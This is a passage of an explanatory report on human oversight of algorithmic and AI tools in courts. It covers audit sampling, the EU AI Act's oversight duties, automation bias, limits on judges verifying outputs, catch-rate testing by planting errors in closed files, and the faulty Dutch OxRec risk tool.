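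The model clause needs a small addition to allow this. It permits reviews of cases that the court chose without regard to whether the judge followed the tool, which covers a random sample. But where departures are rare, a random sample is an expensive way to study them. If judges depart in 5% of cases, 200 files drawn at random will contain only about ten departures. An auditor would do better to draw 100 files at random from the departures and 100 from the rest, and the clause as it stands does not clearly protect that design. A legislature could add this sentence to paragraph 5:

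> An audit does not count as an inspection if nobody who sees the files or the results can identify the judge. Such an audit may sample departures separately from other decisions.

Auditors will occasionally come across something that looks like misconduct, such as a racist remark in a transcript. They should report the remark to the disciplinary body, as a lawyer who heard it in court could, and the body can then find out who made it. They should not report that the judge departed from the recommendation, or that they disagree with the decision. Some judges will not believe at first that auditors will follow this rule, particularly where court software already sends supervisors alerts about unusual rulings, as it can in China. A court can make the rule more credible by publishing it with the other audit rules before drawing the first sample, and by letting judges choose one of the auditors.

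## Giving judges the time, information and power to disagree

A judge who is safe from reprisal still has to notice when a tool is wrong and be able to act on it. *Effective oversight* is human review that detects wrong outputs and changes the result. *Nominal oversight* has the form of review, such as a signature, without that effect. Telling judges to be careful will not make nominal oversight effective, because a careful judge with too many cases and too little information about each will still miss errors.

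### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The definition covers anyone who supervises a machine, including a worker with a stop button beside a factory robot, so a court has to work out what it must do to meet each condition.

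| Condition | What the court must provide | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The judge can reject any output, and her order takes effect without a colleague's approval | Staff prepare release papers only when the tool recommends release |
| Access to the relevant facts | The file, the tool's inputs and its known weaknesses, before she decides | She sees "high risk" but not the missed hearings behind it |
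| Self-control | A list short enough for her to stay attentive to the end | She agrees with the tool far more often in the last hour |
| Fitting intentions | No reward for agreeing with the tool or for speed alone | Judges talk about "clicking through" the outputs |

Judges need real power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. The Croatian panels in Hann-Invest were in a similar position, since they could decide as they liked but a colleague could refuse to release the decision. Lacking a meaningful choice may also change how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. A judge who expects someone to undo her departures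 might stop looking for reasons to depart, though the participants in this experiment were not deciding court cases.

Self-control depends heavily on the work. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can very dull work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy. If a judge has to approve 60 near-identical payment orders in a morning, the court could help by mixing them with other work.

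Intentions are harder for a court to influence, because Sterz and colleagues expect a conflict of roles when the same person uses a tool to make decisions and also has to check it, as every judge with a risk score does. If she spends 20 minutes on a suspected software fault, she will find it harder to finish her list of cases. The court can ease the conflict by having someone else monitor the tool over time, so that the judge only has to decide the case in front of her correctly.

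On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A judge who lacks the time or facts to find an error is therefore not fully to blame for missing it. The researchers warn against treating this as a legal test, and the law may still hold her fully responsible. If a court asks for her signature without giving her time to read, it does little to prevent errors and leaves her to take the blame for them.

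The definition is difficult to apply in advance because it requires "sufficient" knowledge, and whenever a judge misses an error, a critic can say her knowledge was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because pressing a stop button and deciding a sentence require different levels of knowledge. A court can best use the four conditions as a list of things to fix, but it still needs to test separately whether judges catch errors.

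### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes effective oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, the most heavily regulated group that the Act still permits. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

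- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which will normally be the court. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

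The right to disregard an output is the most useful of these for judges. A case-management system that would not let a judge close a case without accepting the draft ruling would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is much weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias by focusing on providers. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it does not control how many hearings the court schedules. A court could interpret its duty of "support" to include giving judges time to read, though the Act does not specify any.

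Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 also omits the system's inputs, which may be what a judge is best placed to correct in bail cases. The New Jersey judge in the Mercedes case found a mistake in the tool's count of pending charges, which he could not have found by studying the final score. Regulators will also have trouble enforcing the article because, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance testing does not easily fit this kind of requirement.

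### Which court tools are high-risk, and from when

An AI system for courts is high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples.

| Classification | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafting judgments or payment orders; selecting precedents and suggesting how they apply to the facts; suggesting text for a ruling from similar cases |
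| In the category but exempt | Sorting new claims by type; improving the style of a judge's own text; listing facts that a finished draft does not address |
| Outside the category | Transcribing hearings; building a chronology from the evidence; assigning cases by workload; anonymising rulings |

The exemptions cover systems that do a narrow or preparatory task, or that improve work a person has already finished. A drafting tool is not exempt just because a judge checks every draft. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect the system's classification.

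Whether summaries fall within the category is less certain. Transcription does not, but the European Commission says the answer could be different if software then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. A chronology differs little from a summary, because it also includes some events and leaves others out, and omitting a phone call can matter as much as omitting an argument.

The examples include no bail or sentencing scores. A machine-learning score built for judges would probably be high-risk. A points checklist such as the PSA might fall outside the Act, because the legal definition of AI is aimed at systems that infer their outputs rather than those that only apply rules written by people.

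Suppliers do not sell general-purpose assistants for judging, but the Act can treat an organisation that gives such a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider. A court that officially adopts an office chatbot to draft judgments could therefore take on a provider's duties as well as its own. It should get legal advice before doing so.

None of these classifications is final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the final guidelines were expected by the end of 2026.

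The duties do not yet apply to court tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these tools. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

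| A court starts using a drafting tool in | What happens later | The duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | No significant redesign | By 2 August 2030 |
| March 2027 | Significant redesign in June 2028 | From the redesign |
| March 2028 | Anything | From the start |

A court that buys a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before anyone has to comply with Article 14. The court would do better to write the article's requirements into the contract while it can still choose another supplier.

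### What the judge sees, and when

Courts and suppliers can present the same output in many ways. Most experiments on these choices predate 2025, and few involved judges, so they are a better guide to what a court should try than to how much it would gain.

A number seen early can pull a decision towards it. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which legal professionals rolled dice to set a prosecutor's sentencing demand. Those who rolled a higher number chose longer sentences, although they knew where the number came from. One explanation is that a high number makes people notice the facts that fit it. A risk score is far more informative than a dice roll, but it could also lead a judge to focus on the facts that fit it.

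The obvious remedy is to have judges form a view before they see the score. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice. The participants, who were recruited online, gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Judges might dislike the extra step too.

Another drawback of forming a view first is that the view may be hard to change. Participants in one laboratory experiment seldom changed their predictions after algorithmic advice. In a court like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the tool, the extra step could make mistakes harder to correct. It is safest where judges have useful information that the tool lacks. A simple version would ask the judge to choose release, conditions or detention with one click before seeing the score, and let her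 change the choice freely afterwards. The court should keep that first choice confidential, for the same reasons as her departure record.

The court must also decide whether to show judges a recommendation along with the prediction. Albright's Kentucky study suggests that a recommendation can change decisions even when judges already know the risk. A court that has not tested its local rule should therefore show only the scores, because a recommendation could influence judges even though the rule may be unsound. If the rule is sound, or if a legislature wants more people released, leaving out the recommendation would give up a useful way to influence decisions.

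Judges also need to know how far to trust the prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve. A value of 0.7 means that if we randomly pick one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, the tool has a 70% chance of giving the higher score to the one who missed court, compared with 50% for guessing. The label "high risk" gives judges none of this information. A local frequency is better, such as "of 100 released people with this score, about 49 came to court", which was roughly the rate for the highest score in two New Mexico districts. Few validation studies report how well predicted risks match actual rates, so many courts will have to calculate the figure themselves.

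Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which software shows uncertainty by producing a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. On some tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to pick from the set. Requiring a judge to do the same would bind her to the tool, but a court could still show her that two levels of supervision fit the case about equally well. Simple confidence scores have had inconsistent effects.

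Explanations can make oversight worse. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave online participants AI help with tasks that included questions from the American law school admission test. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. A fluent explanation of a wrong draft could plausibly make a judge more likely to accept it too. It is more useful to give her something she can check, such as the passage in the file that supports each statement. The law students who reviewed debt cases in Los Angeles had an assistant that quoted such passages, and they caught most of its mistakes, although the experiment did not test the quotations separately from the assistant's other features.

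Training should expose judges to system errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research on industrial process control in which people who encountered system errors in training could become better at spotting them later. A court could build a similar exercise from old files, with some outputs wrong but most of them right, so that judges do not learn to reject everything. The number of people trained is a poor measure of success. UNESCO's programme has reached more than 36,000 judges and other court professionals, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025), but that figure does not measure how many would notice a wrong score. In European law, the new Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee that any individual reaches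 a particular level.

Finally, disagreeing should take no more effort than agreeing. If the recommended box is already ticked, a tired judge can agree by doing nothing. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may follow an output they doubt if rejecting it means filing a report. But extra steps do not always stop people from departing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to an American child welfare hotline while a fault was producing wrong risk scores. The staff followed the wrong scores less often than correct ones, even where departing required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped. A court should still remove the hurdles, since they can deter good departures and do not improve bad ones. It can start by leaving every box empty and counting the clicks each choice takes.

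### The myth of verification

Courts often answer worries about AI by promising that a judge will verify the output. Satterthwaite calls this "the myth of verification", because a judge cannot check some outputs at all and checking others would take the time the tool was meant to save.

A judge using the PSA can check the nine factors and add up the points, but nobody can check at the hearing whether the defendant will come back to court. If the formula is secret, she cannot check the calculation either. She can confirm in a minute or two that a cited precedent exists, but finding out whether it supports the point takes longer. Checking a summary of 300 pages may take nearly as long as reading them.

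Suppose a judge has 20 hearings in three hours, or nine minutes for each. She receives an AI summary of every file, and checking a summary properly takes 30 minutes. Even if she did nothing else, she could check only six of the 20. If each hearing also needs six minutes of talking, she has one hour left, which is enough to check two.

| What she does in each case | Minutes per case | Cases in three hours |
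|---|---|---|
| Holds the hearing | 6 | 30 |
| Holds the hearing and checks three key facts | 11 | 16 |
| Holds the hearing and checks the whole summary | 36 | 5 |

She might check only the files that matter most. Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting outputs for review can help an overseer concentrate. But if four of the 20 defendants face possible detention, checking their files takes two hours and leaves three minutes for each hearing. The other 16 defendants also receive court orders based on unchecked summaries. If software picks the files to review, it may overlook the same facts as the software that summarised them.

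An AI tool saves time only when reading and checking its output takes less time than doing the work unaided. If this judge could read a file herself in 35 minutes, five minutes with the summary and 30 minutes of checking would save her no time. The Los Angeles students worked faster with their assistant, partly, it seems, because it pointed them to the passage they needed.

Before buying a tool, a court can test whether its judges would have time to check the outputs. It can time a few judges as they check a sample of real outputs, multiply the average time by the number of cases on an ordinary list, and compare the total with the hours available. If there isn't enough time, the court can shorten the lists, pay staff attorneys to check the outputs, or do without the tool. If it used the tool without making such changes, its promise that judges verify everything would be false, and a defendant's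 lawyer could show this with the court's own timetable.

As AI tools make fewer errors, the remaining ones become harder for judges to notice. Satterthwaite cites a study in which specialised legal research products hallucinated 17–33% of the time, though current products may well do better. At 17%, a judge who relied on five independent answers would have about a 61% chance of at least one hallucination, so she would soon learn to check. At 1%, the chance would be about 5%. She might check for weeks, find nothing and reasonably decide to use her time for other work. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call this "learned carelessness". Because of it, a court cannot rely on experience with a good tool to keep its judges alert.

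### Summaries and what they leave out

Omissions from a summary are harder for a judge to catch than false statements. If the summary includes a false claim that a witness saw a knife, the judge can check it against the witness's statement. If it leaves out a second witness who saw no knife, nothing in the summary prompts her to look, and only someone who knows the file can notice the gap. Linking each sentence to its source therefore helps judges catch invented facts but does little to reveal omissions.

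The parties are the people most likely to know the file, so a court could give both sides the summary before the hearing and ask what is missing. A defence lawyer has every reason to notice that the summary leaves out the second witness. This takes little of the judge's time and tells the parties what she has read. It works badly when the defendant has no lawyer, and in a bail court where prosecutors rarely attend, nobody may speak for the prosecution. In either case, the judge should read a few core documents herself, such as the police account and the defendant's own statement, and use the summary only to find what she needs in the rest of the file.

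Software can also be limited to checking a judge's draft after she has finished it. One of the exempt tools in the European Commission's examples compares the draft with the file and lists factual questions that the draft seems not to address. It must not suggest the answers. Because the judge uses the tool only after drafting, it cannot shape her first reading of the case. If it misses a point, she is no worse off than she would have been without it, unless she has started to read less carefully because she expects it to catch everything.

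### Drafts and who forms the view

A draft ruling sets out its reasoning, so the judge can test each step. But she reads a complete, well-written answer before she has worked out her own, and this can anchor her view of the whole case, including which issues she chooses to discuss.

A judge can protect her own view by writing down the result and her main reasons, in two or three sentences, before she asks AI for a draft. She can then compare the draft with her note and ask why they differ. Sometimes the draft will be right. A note would be excessive for undisputed payment orders, where a short checklist of legal requirements makes more sense. If a court doesn't have time for even a short note in contested cases, it should not use AI to draft those decisions.

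Editing carries less risk if the judge wrote the original. The European Commission exempts style editing "without changing the content", but somebody has to check whether the content has changed. The judge can do this easily, because she knows what she meant and ordinary word processors can mark every alteration. If "may" has become "must", she can see it in seconds. Courts should require that comparison before a judge signs an edited ruling, and they should not let staff accept all the changes on her behalf.

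### Loss of skill

A judge who always starts from a summary or a draft may slowly become worse at working without one. Satterthwaite fears that judges could become less able to do legal research, write opinions and even reason about cases. She also describes a loss to the courts as an institution, because software that works from patterns in past cases may favour the usual answer. Judges from common law countries, where rulings develop the law, wondered whether the law would stagnate. She bases these concerns on consultations and submissions, and none of the studies of judges described so far measured a loss of skill.

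Oversight depends on the skills a judge needs to recognise a bad answer, so losing those skills matters more than becoming slower at proofreading. Sterz and colleagues give the example of experienced doctors, who may notice a wrong diagnosis that a less experienced colleague would accept. If using the tool erodes a judge's expertise, she becomes a weaker check on it, even if her workload and what she sees on her screen stay the same. The danger is probably greatest for new judges, who may never acquire that expertise.

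Satterthwaite recommends instruction on AI in law schools and in judges' continuing education. That would teach judges about the software, but they also need practice at judging without it. A court could give each judge some ordinary files with no AI output. If a tool saves 20 minutes per file and a judge handles 300 files a year, doing one in ten unaided would add ten hours a year to her work. New judges could spend their first months without drafting tools, much as trainees in other professions learn to do a task by hand before using a machine. Nobody has tested how much unaided work is enough, so one in ten is a starting point.

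Deciding cases without the tool may be unfair to the people involved, who go without whatever benefit it brings. If a court has good evidence that a tool prevents serious errors, judges should instead practise on closed files and compare their answers with a colleague's. That evidence does not yet exist for most court tools, and the Dane County trial found no detectable harm from withholding the PSA.

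## Testing whether oversight catches errors, and acting on the result

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores in ruling out probation and imposed sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had calculated his scores.

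Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which ruled against Loomis. Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a score must warn in writing, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Bradley expected judges to exercise discretion with each defendant.

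The court cited no evidence that judges who read these warnings can tell a sound score from an unsound one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and they had refused a brief from the company that made it.

### Green's objection

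Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, as in Loomis, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that most studies suggest they can't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green also cites evidence from several places that American judges often depart from risk tools to detain people, and do so more often when the defendant is Black.

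He also thinks these policies do harm by making a poor tool look safe and moving the blame to whoever used it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the software companies, who had chosen and built the system, blamed the investigators.

Green finds a contradiction in Loomis. A risk score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, yet the court approved the use of a score in a case where the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The contradiction is not quite complete, because Bradley listed ways a score could legitimately affect a sentence, such as diverting a low-risk offender from prison, and a factor can influence a close decision without settling it alone. Still, an appeal court that follows her reasoning will most readily approve the use of a score that had no effect on the sentence.

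Green proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision, that it predicts accurately and fairly, and that people decide better with it than without it. Researchers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then experiments with the professionals who would use the tool. A public or elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards.

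Some later evidence is more favorable to human oversight. Dane County's judges did better than the PSA's recommendations on two measures, and the law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also note that operators in other fields have caught automated systems' errors. But there is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field that is mostly theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

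Green's demand for evidence is therefore better supported than his general pessimism. But it favours the status quo, because he would normally leave decisions to people alone until there is evidence. Defendants would avoid the harm a bad tool could do, but a bad judge could still harm them. In the mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges did worse than the tool, so a court that tests a tool should test its judges' unaided decisions just as carefully.

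### Two courts with the same departure rate

A court could meet a target for disagreeing with an algorithm without catching any of its errors, yet officials sometimes treat disagreement itself as evidence of oversight. According to Green, European and British data protection regulators have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as fully automated. Bradley reports that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

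Suppose a tool recommends release or detention in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that judges depart from. The *false departure rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they depart from. Because there are only two options, departing from a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and departing from a correct one always creates a mistake.

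| | No oversight | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the 100 wrong recommendations | 0 | 90 | 15 |
| Departures from the 900 correct recommendations | 0 | 60 | 135 |
| Departure rate | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 90% | 15% |
| False departure rate | 0% | 6.7% | 15% |
| **Wrong decisions that remain** | **100** | **70** | **220** |

Court A's judges remove almost a third of the errors, while court B's judges more than double the number of errors. An annual report on departures would not reveal this difference, because it would show the same figures for both courts. Court B's judges depart from wrong and correct recommendations equally often, as they would if they chose at random when to depart.

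Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*W* × *C* > *R* × *F*

where *W* is the number of wrong recommendations, *C* the catch rate, *R* the number of correct recommendations and *F* the false departure rate. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false departure rate. Court A's is 13.5 times as high.

The same judges can do more harm than good if the tool improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and court A keeps its two rates, its judges will catch nine of them but depart from 66 correct ones. That leaves 67 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if they had followed every recommendation. Judges might depart less often once they learn that the tool is usually right, but a court should check whether they do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for research on human oversight, counts the risks introduced by human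 intervention as well as those from the AI.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to notice errors from the general willingness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory's usual measure of ability, *d*′, is zero for someone who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Court A's figures give a *d*′ of about 2.8, and court B's give zero. A memo that tells judges to be more sceptical will probably make them object more often to both wrong and correct outputs, whereas better information could help them catch more errors without objecting to more correct outputs.

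The counts weight all mistakes equally, which few people would accept. A court should report its catch rate separately for wrong recommendations to detain and wrong recommendations to release, since judges who fear a visible failure may be much better at catching one kind than the other. When there are three or more options, a judge may depart from a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong option, so the court has to check the final decision too.

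The main difficulty in testing oversight is finding out which recommendations are wrong. No court register records this, and one missed hearing doesn't prove that a low risk score was mistaken.

### Planting errors in closed files

The most direct test is to plant errors in the AI's outputs and see whether judges catch them. Testers take files from finished cases, or write mock ones, and alter some of the outputs. They might count a dismissed charge as pending, leave a witness out of a summary, or add a precedent that doesn't support the draft's conclusion. Judges then decide the cases under ordinary time limits. Testers should not use live cases, because a planted error could put someone in jail.

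The number of errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% margin of error of *m*, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

With an expected catch rate *p* of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, *n* is about 61. The court would need about 246 answers to narrow the margin to 0.05. These figures assume independent answers, but answers from the same judge or about the same error will resemble one another, so a careful tester would use more.

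Most of the files should contain no planted error, so that the court can measure false departures too. If one file in five has an error, 61 errors require 305 files. With 20 judges sharing the files and spending half an hour on each, every judge would need a little under eight hours. That is a lot of time for a busy court, but less than many training courses take. Afterwards the court can use the same files to train judges on known errors, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends. Each judge would see only about three errors, far too few to rate individuals, so the court has no reason to keep names.

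Judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do in their ordinary work, so the measured catch rate is probably an upper limit. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A court might find that its judges catch 95% of invented citations but only 20% of omitted witnesses, and averaging the two rates would hide how often they miss the omissions.

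*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They tested the code and checked its results, but not in a way that would have revealed the hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. If judges are similar, courts will not be able to measure oversight by easier methods, such as logging how long each judge had the file open or asking judges whether they feel in control.

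### Second reviews, trials and appeals

In a blind second review, a judge from another court decides a real, closed case afresh from the file, without seeing the tool's output or the first judge's order. If the original judges detained 60% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, and the reviewers would have detained only 45% of the same people, the recommendation may have influenced the original judges. But those judges also saw the hearing, which could explain the gap. The court can rule this out by showing the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

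Reviewers also disagree with one another. If two blind reviewers reach different results in 22% of files, a reviewer who disagrees with the original judge in 25% has found very little evidence that the judge made errors. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for example when they share a mistaken belief about out-of-state addresses.

Randomised access, the design of the Dane County trial, tests whether judges do better with a tool than without it. Imai and colleagues explain that a clerk gave out case numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. A trial like this measures the combined effect of the tool and the judge on real people. It doesn't measure how often judges catch the tool's errors, and it needs many cases and years of follow-up. Judges may also learn from the tool and apply its logic to cases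 where they cannot see it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Green cites research suggesting that judges' use of algorithms shifts over time, so one successful trial is not enough to justify ten years of use.

Appeals take no extra work to count, but they are the weakest of these measures. They cover only the cases that someone chose to challenge, and higher courts often defer to the trial judge. Loomis's case reached Wisconsin's highest court, which set rules for the whole state, but at the end nobody knew whether his scores were right. A low reversal rate can mean that judges catch errors or that nobody outside the company can find them.

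None of these methods can supply a correct answer where people disagree about what it should be. Whether a charge was pending on a given date is a matter of fact, so a test can show whether a judge notices a mistake about it. Whether a group of defendants is as risky as its score implies can be checked with statistics about the whole group. But there may be no agreed answer to whether a 19-year-old burglar deserves two years or three, so a "catch rate" for sentence recommendations would only measure agreement with whoever set the test.

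A court can narrow the problem by asking ten experienced judges to decide the test files in advance and keeping only those on which at least nine agree. The files it keeps will be the easy ones, so the result will look better than it should. For the files it drops, it is more honest to report how much judges vary, and whether seeing the algorithm's output changes their decisions, without calling either answer an error.

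### A faulty risk tool in the Netherlands

Some errors are invisible to any judge who sees one case at a time. The Dutch probation service has used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, since 2018. Its staff consider the score when advising judges, prosecutors and prisons, in about 44,000 cases a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The country's justice inspectorate examined OxRec in 2025 and found that, because of three software faults, it had not worked correctly since the service adopted it (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, 2026).

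The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) describes two errors in an algorithm used in probation. The formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison were swapped, and the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectors estimated from simulations that, without these errors, about 21% of cases would have had a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. The ministry gives a figure of 6% for violent reoffending.

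Probation staff were supposed to be the safeguard, and their training material told them that the score only supported their own judgement. But the inspectors found that the service sometimes encouraged them to adopt the score, and that an internal podcast had compared their judgement without OxRec to tossing a coin. No one had explained the tool well enough for staff to recognise when it was less reliable. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary's answers to parliamentary questions, confirms that the inspectorate brought the problems to light.

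These errors would have been easy to find, because the formula is public and fairly simple, and a clerk could have recalculated old scores by hand. If 21% of cases were in the wrong category, the chance that 20 randomly chosen cases would all be in the right one is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%. Checking 20 cases would have taken an afternoon and almost certainly exposed a fault that lasted more than seven years. Nobody outside the company could check COMPAS this way, because its formula is secret. This is a strong reason for courts to refuse secret formulas.

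The inspectors alerted the service's directors in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The ministry said a responsible pause needed careful preparation, and the service had told the inspectors that stopping would cause serious operational problems. During the pause, staff were to use structured professional judgement and have a colleague check their advice. The service had agreed the pause with the courts, prosecutors and prisons, and planned to bring OxRec back after repairs. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed four days after the pause began, listed the tool as "In development".

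Nobody knows how many sentences the faults changed. The inspectors did not study how courts had weighed the advice, and the ministry said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether staff would have advised differently. That is probably true of any single case, but researchers could recalculate the scores across thousands of cases and check whether the advice followed the wrong ones, as others did with the faulty scores at the American child welfare hotline. A real fault provides a ready-made test of oversight if the organisation kept the inputs, outputs and decisions.

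OxRec belongs to the probation service, so this is not an example of a court withdrawing its own tool. The closest court example is in New Jersey, where the supreme court redefined "pending charge" after one trial judge noticed a wrong count. The judge could see that mistake in a single file, but finding the swapped formulas required someone whose job was to check the software.

### Who should choose, audit and withdraw a tool

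In Loomis, responsibility was divided among several parties, and each could blame another. The state's corrections department had selected COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, the company that made it controlled the formula, and judges used the scores for a purpose the tool was not built for. Wisconsin had not finished a validation study.

Judges have a good claim to control the tools they use, because they know the work and their control keeps the government from steering rulings through software. Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide which tools to adopt. But judges also have their own interests. A court could keep a poor drafting assistant because it shortens the working day, or drop a good risk tool because it exposes the judges' mistakes. Most judges also lack the training to detect that someone has swapped a tool's formula.

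A justice ministry has money and technical staff, and can set one standard for every court. Italy has, for now, given its ministry the power to authorise court AI. But a ministry belongs to a government that may also prosecute defendants, pay for prisons and face voters, so it has its own reasons to raise or lower the score at which a tool recommends detention.

Vendors can usually find and fix a fault fastest because they know the software best. But they also get paid as long as the court keeps using it, so they should not decide whether it works. Abrahamson thought her court should have read the company's brief on COMPAS and taken its financial interest into account, which is a sensible way to treat a vendor's evidence.

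Since each of the three has something to gain, it is safer to divide the work:

| Task | Who should do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | A judicial council | It publishes test results and holds a public hearing first |
| Set the cut-offs | The legislature or a public rule-making body | It states how it weighs each kind of mistake |
| Audit the software and the oversight | Auditors whom neither the council nor the vendor can dismiss | They see the formula and the logs, but no judge's name |
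| Suspend the tool | The council, or the auditors alone if they find a serious fault | Each can act without the other's consent |
| Bring it back | The council | The auditors first confirm the repair |

The public should choose the cut-off, rather than a statistician or a vendor, because the choice involves a value judgement even though it looks technical. Suppose a tool recommends detention when the risk of a missed hearing is above 20%. Of five people exactly at the line, one would miss court and four would not. The rule therefore treats one missed hearing and four needless detentions as equally bad. Many people would reject that trade if asked. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations in Dane County might be needlessly severe unless the county considered a new crime serious enough.

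Elected politicians can make this choice badly. New Jersey's legislature ordered recommendations against release for certain gun charges, whatever the score. But an open vote at least shows who made the choice, and judges remain free to depart from the recommendations.

Outside auditors would examine the court's tool and how often its judges as a group catch the tool's errors. Judges may feel that this threatens their independence, but the auditors would have no power over any case or any judge's career. The argument for outside audits is that defendants and victims have the most at stake but no seat on a judicial council. If a court tells them that a judge will catch the tool's mistakes, they are entitled to have someone check that claim.

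European law may eventually require some of this, but a court shouldn't wait to find out. The Dutch inspectors consider OxRec a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, partly because its developers trained it on data about 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find that argument persuasive at first sight but see room for doubt, because people chose the variables and the algorithm only worked out their weights. The swapped formulas would have done the same damage whether or not OxRec counts as a high-risk AI system under the Act.

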